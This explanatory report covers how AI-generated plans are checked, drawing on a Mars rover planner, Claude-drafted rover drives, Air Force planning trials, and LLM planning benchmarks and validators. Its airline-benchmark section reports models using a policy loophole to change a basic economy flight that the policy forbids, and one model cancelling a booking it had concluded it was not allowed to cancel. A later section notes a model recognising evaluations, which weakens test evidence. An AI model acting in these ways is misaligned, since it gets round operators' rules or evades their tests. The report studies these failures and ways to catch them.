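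Waldram suggests several ways to reduce the surplus, such as adding optional activities and letting the battery run lower before it recharges. Another is to correct the predictions. The mission uses three power models that give different results, and the ground model usually predicts less charge than the rover actually has. As a result, operators leave out work the rover could have done. Parjan and Gaines reported early on that 20 percent of the energy saved was wasted because the battery was too full to store it.

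Operators found that they could get around the cautious model by marking an observation as optional, since optional activities don't count against the predicted energy. They then rely on the rover to have enough charge. Hazelrig and colleagues jokingly list this under "Lie, Cheat, and Steal". In an informal analysis of more than 300 Martian days, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities had run successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the other activities. The high rate suggests that the ground model was still too pessimistic, though operators may also have picked activities that were likely to fit.

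### Hardware that needs a steady routine

Flexible timing didn't suit all of the rover's hardware. Turning the sample-handling arm's heater on or off puts extra load on the arm, which can upset its force measurements, trigger fault protection or cause damage. The planner normally let the rover sleep whenever it could, so for sampling the team had to force the rover to stay awake across several activities, which Waldram calls "unnatural" for the planner.

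SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's main arm, has a narrow range of safe temperatures. Waldram says it tolerates flexible heating poorly, whereas Chien reports that flexible heating has improved its measurements. Both may be right. Fixed timetables often overheated the instrument because staff planned for colder weather than the rover encountered, and the planner can start heating later on a warm day. But the instrument leaves little room for error, so its operators have to decide how much flexibility to allow.

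Less conservative timing also made some plans brittle. If heating takes longer than expected, an activity with a narrow window may miss its latest allowed start time and drop out of the plan. When a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the ground software now adds a helper activity 20 minutes earlier, solely to make the rover wake up and start heating sooner. Hazelrig and colleagues call this helper a "shock absorber". It uses some of the energy that the planner was built to save, but operators don't have to work out which activities are at risk.

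### The anomaly reports

By early 2025 staff had filed 25 anomaly reports related to Simple Planner, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. They counted anything new in operations, including the ground tools. Waldram says far more of the reports concerned problems caught on the ground, some of them in simulation, than problems on the rover. Only six involved activities that failed:

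| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Faults in the onboard planner's software | 1.5 |
| Faults in the heating data prepared on the ground | 3.5 |
| A ground procedure | 1 |

The halves appear because one failure, partly due to the planner's software, had more than one cause. An activity never got into the schedule. The other software fault made the rover reject a whole plan file that had arrived by an unusual radio route.

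The heating faults mostly came from bad input. Staff prepared the heating data with new scripts that were imperfect, so people had to check the results by hand and sometimes made mistakes.

Waldram doesn't fully break down the other 19 reports, but they included activities that ran later than expected, mismatches between power models, and errors in the ground model's rules about which activities could run together. Other counts use different definitions. Gaines found five reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software, and Reich and Chien counted six for the onboard planner.

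These anomaly reports are a poor guide to how often the planner did something unwanted, because they could leave out problems that weren't classed as anomalies. Waldram describes the battery drain separately, as an engineering challenge, and operators came to treat wastefully early starts as normal.

Before the first release, staff had also drawn up criteria for returning to fixed timetables. One was that they would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". After the release, heating accounted for more than half of the failed activities, but staff kept using the planner. Hazelrig and colleagues suggest why: operators feel helpless when an autonomous system goes wrong in an unfamiliar way, and they put up with it only because the benefits are large.

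## Plans written by language models, 2025 and 2026

Perseverance's onboard planner schedules the rover's drives, but drivers on Earth normally choose the route. For two drives in December 2025, a language model drafted the route. Also in 2025, the US Air Force began comparing AI-generated plans with those of its own staff, and a language-model agent in a customer-service test found a way around an airline's rules. The drives were a demonstration and the other two cases were tests, so they offer little evidence about routine use.

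### Two drives on Mars

A rover's route is a series of waypoints, fixed places where it starts a new set of instructions. According to JPL, drivers usually place them no more than 100 metres apart to avoid hazards. Between waypoints, the rover's navigation software steers around obstacles, but it only has the view from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead. A badly chosen waypoint can strand a rover. Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

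For the demonstration, JPL's engineers used Claude, Anthropic's family of models that can analyse images as well as text. They supplied orbital images from the HiRISE camera and data on the slope of the ground. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that they provided information gathered over years of driving the rover.

Claude first identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples. It then joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints, criticised its own draft and revised it. Finally, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format that dates from the Spirit and Opportunity mission.

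The engineers ran these commands through a "digital twin", a simulated rover that the mission uses every day. They checked more than 500,000 variables to confirm that the commands would work with the flight software and to predict the rover's positions and any hazards along the way.

The drivers also reviewed the route and changed it. They had ground-level pictures that Claude had not received. In one place these showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor but describes only this one, and it has an interest in its product appearing to have done well.

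JPL's announcement doesn't mention any changes. It says the route was created "without the input of human route planners" and that Claude used the same data human planners rely on. Both statements are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, unless JPL was referring only to the first draft and the orbital data, respectively.

The ripples are not a clear case of a missing constraint, because the people who reviewed the plan had information that the planner lacked. Neither account reports that the simulation found the problem. A simulation can predict a hazard only if the hazard is in its terrain data, so half a million variables may be of little help with a ripple that is clearly visible only from the ground.

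Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve route-planning time, though the saving will depend on how long the drivers still spend on review. Two drives are too few to judge reliability, because a planner that produced a safe route only half the time would still have a one-in-four chance of getting two right in a row.

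### The Air Force's first experiments

The Air Force's newer tools propose responses, which the military calls courses of action, whereas DART only tested deployments that staff had already chosen. The service has tested these tools in a series of experiments named DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The first was a two-week event in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

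The second, that summer, dealt with choosing an aircraft and a weapon for a given target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, six teams from industry and one from the Air Force watched crews do the job without AI before building software to help with it. Crews using the software then competed against crews without it.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the experiments, told The War Zone that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews generated three in about 16 minutes. But he said the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, he described a plan that paired a target with an infrared weapon without accounting for cloudy weather, which can stop such a weapon from detecting its target.

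The War Zone's editors used the word "hallucinations" for such errors in their headline, a word usually used for things a language model has made up. The general's example is closer to a missing constraint, because the weapon and the target both existed and the plan would have worked on a clear day. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and said people would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

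The U.S. Department of War gave a more favorable account. It reported that the software was as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. This improvement was hypothetical, but it is plausible if the fault was a missing rule about something like the weather, since one missing rule can invalidate many options at once.

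Estimates of the software's output also vary. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports 30 times more options than crews produced without AI. Ten options against three is only a little more than three times as many, but the two figures may count different things. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem.

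Checking that many options takes a long time. If 70 percent of 300 options are valid, someone has to find the 90 that are not. At one minute each, an officer would need five hours to read them all. Even if 97 percent were valid, nine would still be invalid. This may not matter to a commander who needs only one good option, provided that someone checks that one properly.

### The third round

For the third experiment, in September 2025, the Air Force set much broader problems. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives as examples planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Tools from six companies competed against military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain.

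| | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft and a weapon to a target | Plan a response to a varied set of problems |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Less than a minute |
| Valid plans from people | About the same as the software | 48 percent |
| Valid plans from software | 70 percent in one case | 97 percent for the best tool |

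The times and percentages for the third round come from the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, also said that his team had observed no hallucinations. This doesn't contradict the general's remarks about the second round, because a plan can fail to account for the clouds without containing invented information. Even the best tool's plans failed 3 percent of the time.

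The results look much better than the general's description of the second round, but the tasks were different, so the rise from 70 to 97 percent doesn't measure progress between rounds. The company behind the best tool had also done a lot of preparation. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, including the commander's instructions and spreadsheets of weapons data, and Ohlund told Breaking Defense that this company had converted all of it into a form its software could use.

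The comparison with people has more serious problems, several of which Ohlund pointed out himself. The organisers deliberately put the staff under pressure and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Security rules kept the new software off the classified networks that the staff normally use, so the staff had to work with unfamiliar substitutes. Many forgot or misremembered what they had read in the briefing, errors the best software did not make.

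The Air Force also compared the best of six tools with its staff as a whole. The best of six human teams would probably have scored above 48 percent. Breaking Defense doesn't explain who judged the plans, what counted as "viable and tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software, so it is hard to tell how unworkable plans were identified or how many the judges may have missed.

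The Air Force says it wants the software to assist its planners rather than replace them, so a fairer test might compare staff with and without it. According to the Royal Australian Air Force's summary of a DASH experiment, AI doubled the number of problems people could address and tripled the number of solutions, with no loss of quality.

Neither Breaking Defense nor The War Zone specifies what kind of AI the companies used. The mention of hallucinations suggests that at least some of the tools included language models, but conventional algorithms may have contributed to both the successes and the errors. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. The Air Force lists generating courses of action as one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

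### A forbidden flight change

The clearest example of a plan that followed the rules but still surprised its testers comes from a made-up airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents by giving them a written policy, tools for reading and changing a booking database, and a customer played by another language model. The policy and tools together serve as the agent's domain model, though much of it is in ordinary English.

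Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes a benchmark task in which a customer with a basic economy ticket asks to fly two days later. The policy forbids changing flights on these tickets, and the benchmark's expected response was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, worked through the policy in its written reasoning and thought of upgrading the ticket first, then changing the flights.

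| Step | Written rule | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Move the basic economy booking to later flights | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" | No |
| Upgrade the booking to economy on the same flights | "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights" | Yes, if no part of the trip has been flown, the whole booking changes cabin and the customer pays any difference |
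| Move the economy booking to later flights | Other bookings may change flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same | Yes, if the booking now counts as economy |
| Return to basic economy (optional) | The same cabin rule | Yes, and the airline refunds any difference |

The agent must also describe each change and get the customer's explicit agreement before making it.

A conventional planner would have found the same route if somebody had coded flight changes with the precondition that the cabin is not basic economy, and cabin changes with the effect of a new cabin. Given the goal of a later flight, the planner would have put the cabin change first.

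However, the plan works only under one reading of the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, points out that "without changing the flights" could mean that a customer can upgrade and keep the same flights, or that a basic economy customer can upgrade only if the flights stay the same. The upgrade itself is allowed under both readings because it doesn't change the flights, but the policy is unclear about whether the old restriction still applies afterward.

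Opus 4.5 also used a second route, cancelling the booking and making a new one. This is harder to defend because the policy lists four grounds for cancelling a flight, such as having booked within the last 24 hours or holding insurance that covers the reason, and many basic economy customers would meet none. Cao notes that the list might govern only refunds, since the policy elsewhere describes insurance as a way to get a refund.

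### Good service or a broken rule

The benchmark scored the upgrade as a failure because, according to Anthropic's system card (a report on the model's tests), the expected response was an outright refusal. The model behaved this way without being told to look for loopholes, and the behaviour persisted across several versions during training.

Anthropic made a corrected version of the airline test, and Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1 to 87.8 percent. The loophole accounts for only part of that increase, because the corrections also fixed other mistakes in the tasks and grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, rose from 70 to 77.4 percent, so the two models, nearly tied on the original test, were about ten points apart on the corrected one.

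*Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety* points out that the system card doesn't give Anthropic's own opinion of the behaviour. The launch announcement, however, calls the upgrade an "insightful (and legitimate)" solution. An article by Anthropic's engineers also describes it as a better result for the customer than the expected one.

There is a reasonable case for that view. The customer gets the flight he needs, the written rules support every step, and the airline sells an upgrade. The airline chose to let basic economy customers change cabin, and someone who has paid for an economy ticket might reasonably expect economy's terms. A helpful human agent might well suggest the same thing.

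The optional last step, returning to basic economy, weakens this case. Suppose basic economy costs $200 and economy $260 on both dates. The customer pays $60 for the upgrade, moves the flight at no charge, then returns to basic economy and gets the $60 back. He has then changed his flight for free despite the ban on changing basic economy flights, and the airline has in effect sold a flexible ticket at the basic economy price. Anthropic describes the upgrade as a route to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent, and concedes in its announcement that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as gaming the rules.

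The policy also has a general rule against offering procedures that neither the customer nor the tools have supplied. An opponent could cite it, but taken literally, it would stop the agent from explaining the airline's policy at all.

Whether the plan was unintended depends on what the operators wanted. Because the airline is fictional, its operators' wishes have to be judged by the people who wrote the expected answers, who did not always agree.

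### Opposite answers from the same policy

Cao, who works at the travel technology company Amadeus, audited the policy and ran three other models on the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, four times each. Two tasks depend on whether a customer can change a basic economy flight after upgrading the ticket. In task 32, the customer wants a nonstop flight on the same day, and the expected answer is to upgrade his ticket and then change the flight. In task 45, the customer has a family emergency, and the expected answer is to refuse the change.

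On task 32, GPT-5 and Mistral-Large-3 treated the upgrade as a way to make the change possible, while Kimi-K2-Thinking treated the restriction as still applying afterwards. Yet on task 45, Kimi tried the upgrade route in one of its four runs, as did GPT-5. A conventional planner's rules have one meaning, fixed when somebody writes the code, whereas these models had to interpret the rules each time, and their interpretation could change between runs.

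Only one of the 12 runs on task 32 passed, compared with six of the 12 on task 45. Some of the failures did not involve the loophole. Mistral never mentioned the upgrade on task 45, and in one run it cancelled the booking after correctly concluding that it was not allowed to. On task 32, each model had one run in which it changed the cabin and the flight in a single command. These runs scored zero, although Cao says they produced the expected final booking.

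Cao found seven tasks in the whole airline test that were affected by gaps in the policy. GPT-5 passed 32 percent of its runs on these tasks and 64.5 percent on the rest, while the other two models scored only about five points lower on the seven than on the rest. Cao argues that the strongest model should not have had the largest drop if the seven tasks were merely difficult. This is suggestive, but seven tasks are a small sample, and several of Kimi's runs ended in tool errors before it reached the disputed rule.

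Another gap in the policy could cost the airline more, though no task yet tests it. The policy lets customers cancel business-class flights but doesn't specify whether this includes tickets they have only just upgraded. If it does, a basic economy customer could upgrade, cancel and receive a full refund.

The airline's booking tools do not check the rules on changing or cancelling flights, and the policy warns agents about this. The benchmark's retail software has more checks, and its tools lock an order once the agent has changed its items. Cao also found two gaps in the retail policy, but no task in which an agent could use them. With only two sections to compare, Cao could not separate the effects of the stricter tools and the simpler policy.

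The airline loophole dates back to the benchmark's first version. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) already had the rules on changing flights and cabins. Barres and colleagues reviewed simulated conversations partly to find tasks with more than one solution, but the loophole remained.

In 2026 Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, announced fixes in *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*. Cao compared the files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks but none to the policy. The customer in task 32 now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, and the one in task 45 now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Both tasks have clearer answers, but a new customer who hasn't mentioned upgrades would raise the same question.

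At least two changes to the policy would settle the matter. Anthropic tested wording that ruled out any path to a flight change, and Opus 4.5 stopped using the loophole. Cao suggests telling agents not to propose an upgrade to make a flight change possible unless the customer asks for one, but doesn't report a test of that wording. If a customer has heard about the trick and requests it, the agent would refuse under Anthropic's wording but would sell the upgrade and change the flight under Cao's.

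## Which checks carry over to plans written by language models

Engineers built the checks described so far for planners that choose from a fixed list of actions, follow an explicit domain model, give the same answer to the same input, and leave a trace people can use to work out why the planner made a choice. A language-model agent may have all, some or none of these properties, depending on how its developers set it up.

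### What each check assumes

| Check | What it assumes | With a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requirements | People can state what a plan must achieve without relying on the domain model | Carries over if a program can read the plan |
| Plan validator | A fixed list of actions and an explicit model of their effects | Someone has to write the model first |
| Simulation | The simulator includes whatever might go wrong | Carries over for a finished plan, less well for an agent that decides as it goes |
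| Runtime guard | Every action passes through a point where software can block it | Works for tool calls, less well for code that the agent writes and runs |
| Comparison with past plans | An archive of similar plans that people accepted | Carries over |
| Human approval | Reviewers have time to read the plan and can understand it | Plans are easier to read, but there may be far more of them |
| Decision log | Engineers can replay a decision, or the log contains the real reason for it | A replay may differ, and the stated reason may not be the real one |
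| Staged release | Early behaviour predicts later behaviour | Weaker if the model changes or recognises a test |

The agent in the airline test can change a booking only through the airline's tools, so its list of actions is fixed. A guard that checks each call to those tools can block a bad one. An agent that writes and runs its own code has no such list, so a guard has to detect broader events, such as a payment or a deleted file.

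An explicit model is harder to obtain. The airline's rules, for example, were in English and could be read in more than one way. A plan validator needs a single reading, so someone has to translate the rules into a formal language, and that person may resolve the ambiguity or fail to notice it.

A planner that always gives the same answer needs only one test run per case, but language models usually choose each word partly at random. Researchers often turn most of this randomness off in experiments, but an agent in daily use may run with it on. One model in Cao's tests tried the disputed upgrade in one run out of four. A single test will probably miss a mistake that an agent makes a quarter of the time, and testers need 11 runs of the same case to bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent, because $0.75^{11} \approx 0.04$.

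Earth Observing One's engineers could reproduce a decision by loading the recorded inputs into a copy of CASPER, but the same randomness means that a copy of a language model may produce a different decision from the same inputs. The agent's written reasoning is much easier to understand than a search trace, but it is another output of the model, and the action is not guaranteed to follow from it. The log's records of inputs, tool calls and their results, and any proposals that other software rejected are more dependable.

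Staged release worked well for Perseverance's planner, whose code stayed the same between releases. The company behind a language model can replace it at any time, and the new version may need its own trials. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a recent Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, which makes behaviour in tests weaker evidence of behaviour in use.

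### How often the plans are valid

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) reported in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that, in early tests, only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans would run without errors and reach the goal.

Newer models have made that finding out of date. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks, running lifts and planning for rovers. The models received each problem in PDDL and had no tools, while the conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem. The validator VAL checked the models' plans. In a second test, the researchers replaced all the names of objects, actions and conditions with random strings.

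| | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu had won a track of the 2023 planning competition, so Gemini's total is impressive, but how the two compared varied widely between domains. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but only 16 of the rover problems, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

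Scrambling the names in a planning problem makes no difference to a conventional planner. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually scrambled the names in a block-stacking domain without changing the problems themselves. A language model's rate of valid plans fell from 67.5 percent with the original names to 40 percent with all of them replaced. This suggests a new kind of modelling fault, in which an engineer gives an action the right effects but a misleading name. ASPEN will still use the action correctly, but a language model may not.

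The model in that experiment always returned an answer, even when the plan was wrong. So where a conventional planner would fail to converge, a language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished.

These benchmarks also accept any valid plan, however wasteful. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on the block problems and found that the model often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from scratch, even where part of a stack was already right. This is a safe way to reach the goal, but it adds unnecessary moves, like the robot example that ASPEN's developers used to explain why planners need preferences.

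Real operations have many more constraints than a typical benchmark. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added one-sentence constraints to four sets of standard problems, and the performance of four reasoning models consistently halved. *LexiCon* (2025) also found that performance declined as the number of constraints grew. Both tests are about a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed, but they are closer to planning under a flight team's rulebook than a plain block-stacking problem is.

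### A model proposes and a validator rejects

Kambhampati and colleagues concluded from the early failures that a language model should generate plans and other software should check them. In their design, LLM-Modulo, a set of critics checks each plan the model proposes. The critics might include VAL, a simulator, and a second language model that comments on style. A controller collects their feedback and sends it to the first model, which tries again until every critic of the hard constraints accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

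People help build the domain model once per domain and complete the specification once per problem. Kambhampati and colleagues kept them out of the planning loop because reviewing every draft would take too long, and because a person who knows the answer can steer the language model towards it without noticing.

With VAL as the critic, the model solved 82 percent of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70 percent of logistics problems. On a version of the block problems with misleading names, it reached only about 10 percent. For comparison, GPT-4 got about a third of ordinary block problems right in one attempt. If each new attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, then 15 attempts would solve

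$$1 - (2/3)^{15} \approx 99.8\%$$

of the problems. The actual figure was much lower, presumably because some problems were beyond the model however often it tried.

Travel planning was harder still. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo with a full set of critics produced an acceptable trip for 20.6 percent of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent using the best earlier method and 1.1 percent when the only critic checked the format.

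These results support a limited version of the claim that a validator makes the generator's reliability secondary. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), the critics likewise ensure that accepted plans are correct, while the generator determines whether the system finds a plan at all. An unreliable generator therefore mostly causes convergence failures, which are preferable to invalid plans because operators can see them.

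*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a successor, adds a runtime guard. A language model first drafts formal rules from a written policy. People then correct the draft and go through the policy clause by clause to find rules missing from the draft. For each task, the agent writes its plan as a kind of flowchart of tool calls and conditions, and a verifier checks every path through it.

One of their rules comes from the airline test and looks much like the rules that Remote Agent's oracle checked. In simplified notation, it is

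$$\forall c\,[\text{Cancel}(c) \rightarrow \exists c'\,(\text{NotFlown}(c') \land c' \prec c \land \text{booking}(c') = \text{booking}(c))]$$

Every cancellation must follow a check, on the same booking, that confirmed the customer had not yet flown. In the worked example, the agent's plan leaves out this check, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent calls any tools.

The agent may still depart from a good plan, and the verifier may run out of attempts before it proves everything. The guard therefore tests each tool call against the rules just before it runs. If it blocks a call, the agent can look for another way forward in the remaining steps of the flowchart. Checking the whole plan also covers actions that must happen later, which Earth Observing One's checks on individual commands could not do.

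He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 207 tasks from three benchmarks. All runs followed the formal rules, compared with 93 percent for the best alternative. For each model and benchmark, the task success rate was also between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

### What the validator inherits

The opposing argument is that a perfect score covers only the written rules. An agent could use the airline loophole and still score 100 percent if the formal rules allowed each step. Checking the policy clause by clause can't reveal a missing rule. *Soteria*'s search for missing rules also focuses on actions that change the database, so it would miss the airline's rule against volunteering procedures.

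A formal rule can be wrong as well as missing. The worked example in *Soteria* allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, although the airline's policy lists three other grounds. The rule was probably simplified to keep the example short, but a verifier would enforce it as strictly as a correct one, and the agent would refuse cancellations that the policy allows.

Each argument is right about a different kind of failure. A validator is good at catching plans that break a written requirement, whatever produced them, but it catches few unintended plans because most of those come from gaps in the requirements. A stronger generator might find more of these gaps, which would fit GPT-5's results on the airline tasks.

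### When the model writes the specification

A language model can also write the formal problem and leave the planning to a conventional planner. This restores the fixed list of actions and the explicit model, and the planner can repeat its decisions. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a related approach in which the language model writes a reusable planning program and a trusted verifier checks it. In both cases, the remaining risk is that the language model has formalised the wrong thing.

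Some developers limit that risk by having people write part of the specification. In *SokoBench* (2026), people wrote and verified the domain model for a box-pushing puzzle, and the language model described only the individual puzzles. This approach is sensible where the rules rarely change.

The errors have become harder to detect over time. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that open models often broke the rules of the formal language, for example by repeatedly misspelling a keyword. GPT models made fewer syntax errors and more semantic errors, such as giving an action the wrong effect. In *Planetarium* (2024), GPT-4o often wrote problems that a planner could solve, but they rarely matched what it had been asked to write.

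A planner stops at a misspelled keyword. According to *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), it also reliably exposes a missing object or an incomplete starting state when either makes the problem invalid or unsolvable. But if the specification leaves out the quantity to minimise, the planner solves an easier problem.

Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, measured the difference between a problem that runs and one that matches the intended specification. They gave models a correct domain model and an English description of a problem. Each result had to pass a parser, a check against the domain model, a planner, VAL and a language-model critic. The models had up to three attempts. These are the results on 60 problems involving time or quantities, with the ranges covering runs with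 and without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Passed every check | Matched the reference specification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93–100% | 22–25% |

The second column understates the models' accuracy. The comparison allowed different names for objects but otherwise required an exact match, even though two different specifications can describe the same task equally well. On simpler problems, where a program could compare the specifications' meaning, GPT-5.5 matched the reference in 93 to 100 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 in all of them. On the harder problems, however, typical faults included a missing or incorrect objective. In the truck example, this would mean leaving out the charge for waiting, and VAL would pass the resulting plan.

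The critic was supposed to catch such errors. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13, which is close to chance. It accepted three of the seven unfaithful specifications and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic, so a stronger model might do better. In an earlier test in *Text2World* (2025), a language model classified domain models as right or wrong with 55 percent accuracy.

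A specification can also contain errors even when it appears to work. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) describes rules written by a language model that let a robot put down an object without first holding it. Some runs succeeded despite such mistakes because the plan happened not to expose them. Engineers can look for these mistakes with a model checker or a planner, as they did in hand-written models such as the drilling rover's.

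### Do models notice what nobody wrote down?

Language models are trained on a lot of text about how people behave, so they might recognise an unwanted plan that a validator passes. The best evidence for this is in *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026). Its system writes both the domain model and the problem from a short English description, gets a plan from a conventional planner, and then has a language model check the plan. For this check, the language model is given the English description but not the formal specification, much as Remote Agent's second set of requirements was separate from its domain model.

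In one of the four test domains, a robot arm moves rings between pegs. The description omits the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another. The system solved 12 of the 30 problems in this domain without the reader and 28 with it. Across all 106 problems, the number of plans that failed in a separate simulator fell from 28 to nine when the system used the reader.

The reader did not help in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the system solved 17 of 20 problems without it and 15 with it. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once, so the drop may be due to chance. The result also depends on the model, as 31 plans failed even with the reader when Gemma 4 replaced DeepSeek v4 Flash.

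*Meta-Ctrl* (2026) reports a smaller gain from common sense. A search that used only formal constraints completed 83.8 percent of the tasks in one test, and adding a language model raised this by 6.9 points. The model removed choices of object that "no person would pick". But common sense may also lead a model to leave out unusual steps that are necessary. Some actions that the tasks required, such as plugging something in, almost never appeared in the model's own suggestions.

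Social norms are a harder test than the physical facts involved in rings and pegs. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests them with 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, an agent could reach its goal in an acceptable or an unacceptable way, for example by using a pedestrian crossing or by walking straight across the road. The instructions didn't mention the norm, but the picture contained what the agent needed to recognise it. The models tested were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

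The models reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials and followed the norm in 24.7 percent. A broad hint, such as "traffic rules", raised the rate of following the norm to 43.9 percent, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8 percent. For the norm of staying out of private rooms, stating the rule raised the rate from 0.7 to 71.3 percent.

The main difficulty was noticing that a norm applied, more than knowing the norms. When Gemini received a plain description of the relevant facts in the scene, with no rule, it followed the norm in 67.1 percent of trials instead of 21.6. Giving it five general norms from a large collection hardly helped. This difficulty in noticing is a good reason to use a separate reviewer, but a second model told to look for broken norms is in a similar position to the models that got the broad hint. On these figures it would still miss many broken norms, although Zhao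 and colleagues tested planning rather than reviewing.

An agent could also ask the user what they want. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) removed some of the goals from formal planning problems and had models infer the missing goals from the plan the user expected. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, named all the missing goals and no others in 15 to 56 percent of problems, depending on the domain. None of the models asked a question without being told to, though the prompt had requested an answer. When the prompt told them to ask, results improved greatly in some domains. The models were fairly small, and the missing goals were random facts about blocks or satellites, so common sense could not have helped much.

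### Learning the norm from past operations

An archive of past plans is another source of unwritten rules. Earth Observing One's modellers compared commands by hand. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work for robots and cars by looking for limits that past journeys stayed within. From recordings of people steering a robot along pavements, the program learned to keep at least 0.48 metres from others, or 0.6 metres when fewer than three people are nearby.

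An archive of acceptable journeys contains no bad examples to show where the limits lie, so Nukapotula and colleagues created some by altering the recordings, for example to make a car speed or follow too closely. The program caught 45.7 percent of the hardest-to-detect violations with these examples and none without them. In a driving test, limits learned from ordinary traffic cut a language-model driver's collisions from 14 to four.

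The method can only find limits on quantities that someone recorded, such as speed and distance. It also treats everything in the archive as acceptable and flags departures from it, so comparing ORION's routes with UPS drivers' old ones would have flagged the improvements too.

### Rerouting a broken-down van

A made-up example shows how the checks work together. At 11:00 a delivery firm's van breaks down with four deliveries on board, weighing 300 kilograms in total and including medicines for a clinic. Two other vans are nearby. Each can carry 1,000 kilograms, and they already hold 800 and 600. The firm has a language-model agent that proposes new routes, but a dispatcher still approves each one.

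The agent first moves everything to the fuller van. This brings the van's load to 1,100 kilograms, so the validator rejects the plan. The agent's second plan uses the other van, which will then carry 900 kilograms. The driver finishes his own deliveries before starting on the extra ones, reaches the clinic at 15:40 and returns at 16:30. The domain model has the clinic open from 08:00 to 17:00, so the plan is valid.

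The plan also meets the firm's separate written nine-hour limit on drivers' shifts, since the driver started at 08:00. Simulating afternoon traffic adds 20 minutes, so the van reaches the clinic at 16:00 and returns to the depot at 16:50, still within the limit. The runtime guard blocks overloaded vans and cancelled orders, and the plan contains neither.

The comparison with past plans produces two warnings. The first is that the driver will visit a street he has never served, which is harmless. The second is that the clinic's delivery is planned for 16:00, although its last 50 deliveries all arrived between 08:40 and 11:20. The dispatcher rings the clinic and learns that the only person who can sign for medicines leaves at 13:00.

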